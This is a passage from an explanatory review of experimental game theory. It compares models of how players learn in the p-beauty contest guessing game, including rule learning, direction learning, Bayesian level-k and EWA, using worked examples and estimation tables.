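| One shared disposition | 7.3 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Direction learning | 34.2 | −11.1 | 10.7 |

The negative number means that when the simulated players were direction learners, rule learning was at least 11 points behind in 95% of cases. Because rule learning fits the choices of direction learners poorly, its lead in the real data is more convincing.

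Rejecting a rival model in this way does not show that rule learning is true. Checking that would also require simulating rule learners to see whether leads of 7 and 34 points are typical of them. Both models could fail if real players follow neither.

The rejection of a single shared disposition is the more informative of the two. That model gives all players the same probabilities in each round, so a player's early guess doesn't help predict that player's next choice of rule. Its failure means that players who start high tend to stay higher than others for a while.

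### Whether the number of parameters changes the ranking

The Akaike criterion adds a penalty of 2 per parameter and leaves the ranking in the first table unchanged. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a larger penalty per parameter, the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is 4.7 if each of the 115 players counts as one observation and 6.1 if each guess does.

Rule learning still ranks first under either version. It leads the shared-disposition model by 14.6 points before the penalty for its extra parameter, which is at most 6.1. Even with the paper's count of eight parameters for that model, the added penalty for rule learning would be only 12.3.

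Direction learning is ahead of fixed rules by 9.0 points on twice the log-likelihood, but the penalty for its two extra parameters is 9.5 or 12.3 points, which puts it behind. So this version of direction learning describes the guesses no better than a model in which players ignore the results and sometimes switch rules at random.

That is a poor result for a theory that predicted 73% of the changes in Nagel's own test, and it may be partly due to how Stahl completed the theory. Nagel's theory doesn't specify how far players adjust, so Stahl assumed that everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the best factor. He also calculated each player's later factors from only the first guess and the group's results, so the player's guesses in rounds 2 and 3 don't affect the next prediction. In Nagel's theory, a player looks back at the last guess, whatever it was. A version that did this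 might do better, so the 34 points count against only one reasonable form of direction learning.

### Other checks on the rule-learning model

Stahl tried adding a fifth rule, step 4. The log-likelihood fell slightly, from 301.93 to 301.90, and the estimated share of players disposed to step 4 was exactly 0. The fit can get worse because the models are not nested, since a player who can use five rules puts some probability on the extra one. In 1,000 experiments simulated from the larger model, that model always fitted better, so Stahl rejected the larger model. Some players did guess that low. With p = 1/2, Nagel put a fifth of the last-round guesses beyond step 3. But the early targets were far above the step-4 guesses, so players had no success with step 4 to learn from.

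Play differed more between sessions than between the two values of p, which can share one set of parameters. Stahl could reject the hypothesis that the three sessions with p = 1/2 were identical, but could not reject it for the four sessions with p = 2/3. He expected some variation between sessions, because a model that gives everyone the same learning rate makes differences between people show up as differences between groups.

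Stahl checked the rule-learning model's 32 predicted adjustment factors and only 2 failed, but he did not run this check on the other models, so it does not help to rank the models.

In his simulated experiments, players disposed to step 2 made up 28% of the population and won 43% of the prizes.

All these comparisons use the data that Stahl fitted the models to. The level-k models of the 11–20 game showed that a good fit to one game does not guarantee good predictions elsewhere, so a test on new groups would have been more informative than another significance test on the same groups.

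### Whether depth of reasoning rises

Nagel and Stahl drew opposite conclusions from the same guesses. Nagel found no support for increasing depth, and Stahl found strong support for it.

He attributes the disagreement to movement that the aggregate hides. Combining his estimated shares with the rule probabilities for the first session shows how this works. The percentages exclude the random type.

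| First session | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 41% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Step 1 | 23% | 17% | 9% | 6% |
| Step 2 | 29% | 51% | 74% | 83% |
| Step 3 | 7% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Average number of steps | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The average number of steps rises from one to nearly two, while the share of players using step 3 falls because the few who preferred it learned to take fewer steps. The most common step, however, stays the same in rounds 2 to 4.

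The dispute is partly about wording. Nagel claims that the majority does not go beyond step 2, while Stahl claims that many players catch up with step 2. Both claims are true in the first session.

The models differ in what they predict for later rounds. If nearly everyone uses step 2, the average is p² times the previous average and the target is p³ times the previous average, which is the step-3 choice. Players who learn from results should then move to step 3, later to step 4, and so on, so Stahl's model predicts that depth keeps rising. If depth of reasoning has a ceiling near two, it should stop rising at about step 2.

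Four rounds give players only three results to learn from, and they use most of those to reach step 2. In the model, step 3 becomes dominant in just three of the seven sessions, and only in the last round. A fifth or sixth round would not help much where the numbers are already tiny. The third session ended with an average of 0.4, so steps 1 to 3 in the next round would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which people who round to whole numbers would all write as 0. Stahl expected the average to be below 1 in a fifth round. That seems too pessimistic for five of the sessions, whose last averages were between 8 and 17, but they would soon have the same problem.

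He proposed using the interval from 0 to 10,000 in games of six or seven rounds. The same average would then be 40, and the next steps would be 20, 10 and 5, which people can tell apart.

### Games with ten rounds

Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental 'Beauty Contest' Games*, kept the usual interval but ran some longer games. Students at the University of Pittsburgh aimed for half of the mean, median or highest guess. Each target had three sessions of four rounds and one of ten.

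As in Nagel's sessions, depth of reasoning did not increase significantly over the first four rounds in any version of the game. It did increase towards the end of the ten-round median game, where no guesses remained in the shallowest classes in the last four rounds. There was no such rise in the ten-round games based on the mean or the highest guess.

Duffy and Nagel attribute the contrast to wild guesses. A single guess of 90 can double a small mean, so a player who fears one has good reason to guess above the number they would reach by careful reasoning. A step-2 guess in the mean game may therefore come from someone who could easily have reasoned further. The explanation is sensible, but it rests on a single ten-round session of each kind.

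In the same sessions, direction learning predicted most players' changes in four of the last six transitions of the mean game and five of six in the median game, but it often failed in the game based on the highest guess, where the target had no clear trend. Stahl's data came from the early rounds, when direction learning usually works best, but rule learning still outperformed it.

*Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) provides much stronger evidence on long games. At the University of Arizona, 780 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with p = 0.7 and $6 for the winner of each round. The students first took an abstract reasoning test, and they knew whether each member of their group had scored in the top or bottom half of the session.

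The model has five types that each stay at one level, from 0 to 4, counted from the previous round's average, and four types of rule learner. A rule learner uses level k in round 2 and level k + 1 in round 10, and the probability of using the higher level rises steadily in between.

| Group | Rule learners | Average level, round 2 | Average level, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers with high scorers | 63% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
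| Low scorers with low scorers | 66% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| High scorers in mixed groups | 60% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Low scorers in mixed groups | 28% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The averages for the two rounds follow from the estimated shares of each type. A model without rule learners fitted significantly worse and did not reproduce the growing gap in earnings between high and low scorers in mixed groups. The full model did reproduce this growing gap, though the gap was somewhat smaller than in the data.

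Depth rises when players have time, as Stahl argued, but it rises slowly. After ten rounds the average was still only about two levels, which is closer to Nagel's account than to a steady rise. Gill and Prowse also tried adding players who climb two levels. The BIC favored neither model, so we can't tell from their data whether a few people climb that far.

Their results give stronger support to rising depth than to Stahl's explanation for it. Rule learners in their model move up on a fixed schedule, whether or not the higher level would have won, and can never move down, so the model can't detect the retreat from step 3 that Stahl found in the early rounds. Whole-number guesses also stop revealing a player's level once a group reaches the equilibrium, because every step from an average of 0 is 0. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29% of cases in groups of high scorers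 and 13% in groups of low scorers.

People can also learn a deeper rule from someone who already uses it. In *Revealing the depth of reasoning in p-beauty contest games* (2025), winners explained their reasoning to the group in up to 30 words and then stopped playing. The remaining players imitated the winners' level. In Nagel's sessions, players saw only numbers, so they had to work out for themselves which rule had produced the winning number.

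### The 2011 simulations

A model with a good log-likelihood may still fail to reproduce a whole session. The models in Stahl's comparison predict each round from the real average of the round before, so an error in round 2 never carries over into round 3. In a simulation, the model predicts from its own averages, and small errors can accumulate.

Marian and colleagues ran simulations of this kind. They gave the simulated players the first-round guesses for p = 2/3, which they read off Nagel's published graph, and averaged 100 runs of the remaining rounds. They tested Stahl's model and direction learning, in which each player moved a random part of the way towards the best factor. Guesses fell under both models, but neither came close to the real averages.

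A refined version of Stahl's model makes the probability of using a rule proportional to its propensity. Of the three values tried for β₁ (β₀, 2β₀ and 4β₀), β₀ came closest.

The poor match is stronger evidence against the simulation than against rule learning. Marian and colleagues write that neither original model specifies how to generate a guess, although Stahl's description of the bootstrap does. Their shortcut is to draw 100 random numbers and keep the one with the highest density, which changes the behaviour a great deal. In the fourth session, where p was 2/3, a player disposed to step 0 uses step 0 in round 2 with a probability of 60% and step 2 with a probability of 20%. But guesses at step 2 lie much closer together, so the overall density there is about two and a half times as high as at step 0, and someone who always picks the densest point will choose step 2. The other possible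 mistake, putting the densities on the wrong scale, would have the opposite effect, because it would slow learning.

The refined version has weak support of its own, because Marian and colleagues gave the model the first average and chose its weights by looking at the three averages it then had to match. Gill and Prowse ran a better test of this kind. They simulated rounds 2 to 10 for their 260 groups from the real first-round averages, drawing types and guesses as their model specifies. The simulated averages stayed close to the real ones throughout.

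### Rule learning in matrix games

Rule learning is hard to study in the guessing game because the guesses shrink until the rules are indistinguishable. Stahl therefore moved to symmetric matrix games, in which two players choose from the same short list of options and a table gives the payoff for each combination. The options don't shrink, so a rule is as easy to recognise in the last round as in the first.

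Rules in these games have to be more general than "multiply the last average by p". The University of Texas at Austin's introductory web page, *Welcome to the World of Rule Learning*, gives as examples choosing the best response to what people have chosen so far and choosing a Nash equilibrium. It contrasts rule learning with standard models, in which players learn only which options have given high payoffs. Such players can get better at a game but cannot become more sophisticated, because they have no rule to improve.

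Stahl (1999), in *Evidence based rules and learning in symmetric normal-form games*, first tested rule learning with games in which players saw the distribution of everyone's past choices. The results supported it and showed that people differ. The larger test, *Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games*, had similar results with runs of 15 rounds, nearly four times as long as Nagel's sessions.

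In the matrix games, rule learning was compared with Nash learning and Cournot dynamics, which resembles simple adaptation in the guessing game. The data strongly rejected both alternatives, so rule learning's success is not due only to some peculiarity of the guessing game. The matrix games can't settle the dispute over depth of reasoning in the guessing game, though, because the rules differ and a player who learns to respond to past choices is not counting steps from an average.

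Unlike learning about options, rule learning also predicts that players will carry the rules they learn into a game with different options, where knowing that the third option used to pay well is useless. *Between-game rule learning in dissimilar symmetric normal-form games* (Haruvy and Stahl, 2012) tested this with a sequence of ten different games, each played three times, and found that rule learning carried over from one game to the next.

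## Revising beliefs about other players' levels

A rule learner moves towards whichever rule would have done well, without needing a view of how the other players think. Players can also use the results to judge how many steps the others reason, and then go one step further. A player who expected the others to take one step, and then sees an average that fits two, should take three.

After one round in a large group, learners who revise their beliefs about opponents and learners who rely only on past success reach the same conclusion, because the rule that would have hit the target is always one step beyond the average. They differ when the opponents change. A student who hears that the next group consists of game theorists has a reason to take more steps if she chooses based on her beliefs about opponents, but not if she relies only on past success.

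### One round of updating

Ho, Park and Su (2021), in *A Bayesian level-k model in N-person games*, let both the starting point and the levels move. Level-0 players adjust to past play, which the paper's title for one half of the model calls adaptive learning. Higher-level players revise their beliefs about the others' levels, which is the other half, sophisticated learning. A round has four parts:

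1. Level-0 players choose a number that depends on earlier results, such as an average of past targets.
2. A higher-level player works out what each level would choose from that starting point, and weights these numbers by the probability that the others are at each level.
3. The player makes a best response to the average this implies.
4. After seeing the result, the player uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of the levels that predicted it well.

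Suppose p is 2/3, the group is large and level 0 chooses 50. A player thinks the others are all at level 1, with a probability of 70%, or all at level 2. The player therefore expects an average of 30 and guesses 20. The actual average is 25. If the player thinks group averages miss the predicted number by a standard deviation of 5, the update looks like this:

| Others' level | Belief before | Predicted average | Density at 25 | Belief × density | Belief after |
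|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 33.3 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 22.2 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 60% |

The target was 16.7. If level-0 players give equal weight to that target and their first choice of 50, they now choose 33.3, so level 1 is at 22.2 and level 2 at 14.8. The player expects an average of 17.8 and guesses 11.9. Leaving out one or both kinds of learning gives higher guesses:

| Next guess | Old beliefs | New beliefs |
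|---|---|---|
| Level 0 stays at 50 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| Level 0 moves to 33.3 | 13.3 | 11.9 |

The shift in beliefs depends on how much scatter the player expects. With a standard deviation of 10, the same average would raise the probability of level 2 to only 37%.

*LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023) describes the same kind of updating in another game, where players initially give levels 0 to 3 equal probability. In the guessing game, players all choose at once, so they can revise their beliefs only between rounds. In games with several stages, they can do so before the next move, as in the model in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022).

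### Ten rounds of guesses

In the doctoral thesis *Essays on Bounded Rationality in Games and Markets*, Park (2014) fitted an earlier version of the model to the 2,770 guesses made in the games with p = 0.7 and 0.9 in the 1998 experiment with groups of three and seven.

Players in this version don't hold probabilities over levels. Each has a single number for the level of the other players taken together, and it can be a fraction. If x₀ is the level-0 choice and n the size of the group, a player at level r guesses

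q^r × x₀, where q = p(n − 1)/(n − p).

The factor q is p corrected for the player's own effect on the average. With p = 0.7 and three players, q is 0.61, so if level 0 chooses 50, a guess of 20 is level 1.85. Park allowed fractional levels because only 25% of first-round guesses were within half a point of the choice predicted for a whole-number level. Moving the starting point to 89.8, the best alternative, raised this only to 28.6%. But with fractional levels, every guess below the starting point has a level, so hardly any single guess can contradict the model. The model therefore has to be tested on how guesses change from round to round.

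In the model Park estimated, players infer after each round which level would have produced the others' average. They combine it with the levels they inferred earlier, giving older ones less weight, and then play one level above the result. Level 0 chooses a weighted average of an initial number and the past targets. Each player's ten guesses depend on the same unknown initial belief, so Park averaged the likelihood over 1,500 simulated beliefs.

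| Model | Level 0 moves | Beliefs about levels move | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | Yes | 8 | −2,939.9 |
| Belief revision only | No | Yes | 6 | −2,947.0 |
| Moving level 0 only | Yes | No | 6 | −2,972.6 |
| Weighted fictitious play | Yes | No, everyone is at level 1 | 4 | −2,992.9 |
| Fixed levels, fractions allowed | No | No | 4 | −3,403.1 |
| Fixed whole levels | No | No | 3 | −3,459.6 |

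Models with fixed levels fit ten rounds of guesses very badly. The full model gives a typical player's ten guesses about five times the density that the better of the two fixed-level models gives them. Without learning, a model can produce the small numbers of the later rounds only if players reason deeply from the start. In the fixed-level model with whole-number levels, players on average expect the others to be at level 11, counting down from 100.

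Either kind of learning alone closes more than 90% of the gap in log-likelihood between the model without learning and the full model. The full model's log-likelihood falls by 33 points without belief revision and by 7 if level 0 is fixed. Weighted fictitious play, a learning model in which everyone responds to an average of past targets, is 53 points behind the full model. The 7-point difference is significant at the 1% level in the usual likelihood-ratio test with two parameters. But the model with a fixed level 0 has the better BIC if each guess counts as an observation, and the full model does only if each player counts as one. These data therefore give weak support to a moving level 0 once the model includes belief revision.

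Park also tested, without fitting the whole model, whether players' levels rise. If only the starting point moved, the rescaled guesses would have the same distribution in the first and last rounds. They were significantly lower in the last round, which supports Stahl's view that levels rise.

### What the estimates imply

Park's model has an estimated starting point of 81, far above the usual 50. With p = 0.7 and three players, one step from 81 leads to 49.5, close to the only clear peak in the first-round guesses, which was around 50. The model has no level-0 players, so someone who picked 50 without thinking counts as level 1. About 60% of players begin by believing that the others are close to level 0. The estimates also imply that about 15% expect the others to be beyond level 25 and so aim below 4 in the first round, although only 2% of choices in that round were at the equilibrium.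 The errors have a standard deviation of 20, large enough to hide this mismatch.

The estimated memory for levels is very short, with evidence from one round counting only 8% as much as evidence from the next. For example, a player in a group of three with p = 0.7 who thinks the others are at level 0 guesses 49.5. Suppose the others average 25, which corresponds to level 2.4. With Park's estimates, the player's belief about the others' level rises from 0 to 2.2, while the level-0 choice falls only from 81 to 74. The player now expects the others to average 25.1 and guesses 15.3.

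A player who remembers only the last round, and thinks level 0 will stay put, forecasts almost exactly what the others have just done, because the player converts the others' average into a level and then converts that level back into the same average. Guessing from this forecast is Cournot behaviour, or one step from the last average, and Park notes the resemblance to Cournot dynamics. After the opening rounds, someone who never thinks about levels could therefore make nearly the same guesses as someone who revises beliefs about them, so the better fit of belief revision is weak evidence that players think about levels at all. The short memory also agrees with Stahl's finding that players drop old evidence faster than Bayesian updating would.

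Leaving out one kind of learning can distort the estimates of the other. If the model holds beliefs about levels fixed, level 0 appears to have almost no memory of past targets, each of which keeps at most 7% of its weight from one round to the next, compared with 88% if beliefs can change. A researcher who fitted only the simpler model would conclude that players react to the latest target alone.

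In the published version, Ho, Park and Su found that both the adjustment of level 0 and belief revision were significant in the guessing game. Only the adjustment of level 0 was significant in a game of competing firms, and only belief revision was significant in an auction. Evans, Gibbs and McGough (2024), in *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast*, also let both level 0 and players' depth of reasoning change over time. But their players change depth in response to forecast errors, including the errors they would have made at other depths, which is closer to rule learning than to revising beliefs about opponents.

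### Learning which numbers win

Experience-weighted attraction learning, or EWA, does without levels. Every number has an attraction, a score based on the payoffs it has earned or would have earned, and players choose by logit response to these scores. After round t, the attraction of number j is

A_j(t) = [φ × N(t − 1) × A_j(t − 1) + w_j × π_j(t)] / N(t).

Here π_j(t) is the payoff that the number j would have earned in round t, φ is the share of past experience the player keeps, and N measures how much experience has built up. The weight w_j is 1 for the number the player chose and δ for all others.

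Suppose three players choose 40, 30 and 20 with p = 0.7. The target is 21, so 20 wins. The player who chose 40 earned nothing but would have won with any whole number from 7 to 19, so experience-weighted attraction (EWA) learning raises the attraction of each of those numbers by δ times the prize. If δ is 0, EWA is plain reinforcement learning, in which only actual winnings matter, so the player learns nothing from this round. If δ is 1 and the experience weight N builds up in a particular way, EWA is the same as weighted fictitious play.

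In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted several learning models to 70% of the players in a guessing-game experiment and used them to predict the choices of the other 30%.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood, 580 new guesses | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWA | 5 | −2,042 | 6% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 2 | −2,051 | 7% |
| Self-tuning EWA | 1 | −2,119 | 8% |
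| QRE | 1 | −2,497 | 4% |
| Reinforcement | 2 | −2,504 | 6% |

A random guess would be right 1% of the time. Reinforcement predicts poorly because most players win nothing in most rounds. EWA has the best log-likelihood, but it leads fictitious play by only 9 points, so its extra flexibility adds little in this game.

Self-tuning EWA replaces most of the free parameters with formulas. The formula for φ, for example, makes players give less weight to past experience when the others do something new. If the others choose a different number every round, as they often do in the guessing game, φ falls from 0.75 in the second round towards 0.5. Camerer and colleagues also replaced the real first-round choices with those predicted by a cognitive hierarchy model. The guessing-game scores didn't change, so a model of first-round thinking can supply the starting point for a model of learning.

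EWA players look back at the numbers that would have won, although the next target will probably be lower. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, therefore added sophisticated players, who forecast what everyone else will do and respond to that. According to Park, these players allow both for adaptive learners and for others like themselves. In a large group, if adaptive players guess a and a sophisticated player believes that a share s of the group is sophisticated, the guess is

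p(1 − s)a / (1 − ps).

With p = 0.7 and a = 20, a player who thinks nobody else is sophisticated guesses 14, and a player who thinks half the group is sophisticated guesses 10.8. The extended model described and predicted behaviour better than plain EWA in guessing games and repeated trust games. Some players in the model also look several rounds ahead and try to teach the others what to expect. Such teaching should matter much less in the guessing game, where one player's gain is another's loss.

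Unlike the players in the Bayesian level-k model, the sophisticated players don't change their depth of reasoning. Their guesses fall because the adaptive players' guesses fall. The published log-likelihoods can't be used to rank the two models, because Park scored all the guesses with a continuous density, while Camerer and colleagues predicted whole numbers chosen by new players.

### Ability and the ability of opponents

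Gill and Prowse told students whether their opponents had scored high or low on the reasoning test, so their data show whether students' levels depend on what they know about their opponents. Their model lets the share of each type vary with the student's own score and the opponents' scores.

High scorers used higher levels on average when their opponents were also high scorers, but the difference was small, about 0.2 of a level in both the second and the last round. Low scorers did not respond to their opponents' ability. Similarly, the abler students in Barcelona adjusted to their opponents' label in one-shot play. Past success with a rule can't explain a response to a label, so at least the high scorers seem to have held beliefs about how others reason.

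Students used lower levels than those that would have earned them the most. Gill and Prowse simulated the earnings of each type and compared them with the earnings of the most profitable type for the same kind of student and group.

| Group | Average loss from not using the best type |
|---|---|
| High scorers with high scorers | $4.59 |
| High scorers in mixed groups | $4.61 |
| Low scorers with low scorers | $5.75 |
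| Low scorers in mixed groups | $7.75 |

Students earned about $20 from the ten rounds, so these losses are substantial. Low scorers in mixed groups had the most to gain from revising their beliefs because they faced more able opponents, but they were the least likely to move up a level. They may not have noticed how the others were playing, or they may have noticed but been unable to work out a better guess.

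Gill and Prowse also gave personality questionnaires to 270 of the students. More agreeable and emotionally stable students chose numbers closer to the equilibrium and used higher levels. The effect of cognitive ability on choices was about 75% larger than that of personality, and controlling for one did not change the effect of the other. One possible reason for the personality effect is that agreeable people are better at working out what others think, a claim Gill and Prowse support with earlier psychological research.

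### Beliefs and choices together

All these models infer beliefs from guesses. In their October 2026 paper on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gill and Rosokha also used stated beliefs. At Purdue University, 394 students played 25 repeated games, each against a randomly chosen opponent. In every round, each player cooperated or defected, and there was a 75% chance of another round. Students picked one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move, instead of choosing round by round. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many of the others would choose each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates.

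A level-0 player picks each strategy with equal probability. A level-1 player believes the others do this, and a level-2 player believes the others choose strategies that do well against random play. Gill and Rosokha assigned a student to a level only if the student's beliefs were close to that level's beliefs and the chosen strategy was close to the best response to the student's own beliefs. They measured closeness by the share of the possible payoff the student gave up, and allowed a loss of about 11% in the first game and 12% in the last.

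Choices alone could not have separated the levels. A student who always defects may be level 1, expecting the others to spread evenly over the ten strategies, or level 2, expecting them to defect. A student might also defect out of confusion or by imitating someone else. Stated beliefs distinguish the level-1 students from the level-2 students, and often show that a student who defected for another reason does not fit the level-k model.

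| Consistent with | First game | 25th game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Students moved from level 1 to level 2 with experience, and those with higher reasoning scores were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1. Their beliefs are also evidence that they came to expect more reasoning from others, and this evidence does not depend on level-k classification or on a model that converts choices into beliefs. In the first game, 187 students belonged to groups whose typical beliefs were close to an even spread over the strategies, compared with 113 in the last. However, about a third of the students fitted neither level, and experience did not reduce that share.

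The same method could separate the two kinds of learner in the guessing game. Suppose p is 2/3, the last average was 30 and a player guesses 13.3. The player may be responding to a forecast that the others will average 20, one step below 30, or may be repeating a two-step rule that worked before, with no particular forecast. Asking for the expected average before each guess would help to tell these apart, and would show whether forecasts move as far after each result as the Bayesian model predicts. According to Gill and Rosokha, Danz and colleagues estimated levels once from beliefs and once from choices in an earlier repeated-game study, and found that the two estimates were largely consistent for the same person. Gill and Rosokha know of no earlier study of any game that used beliefs and choices together to estimate how many people are at each level.
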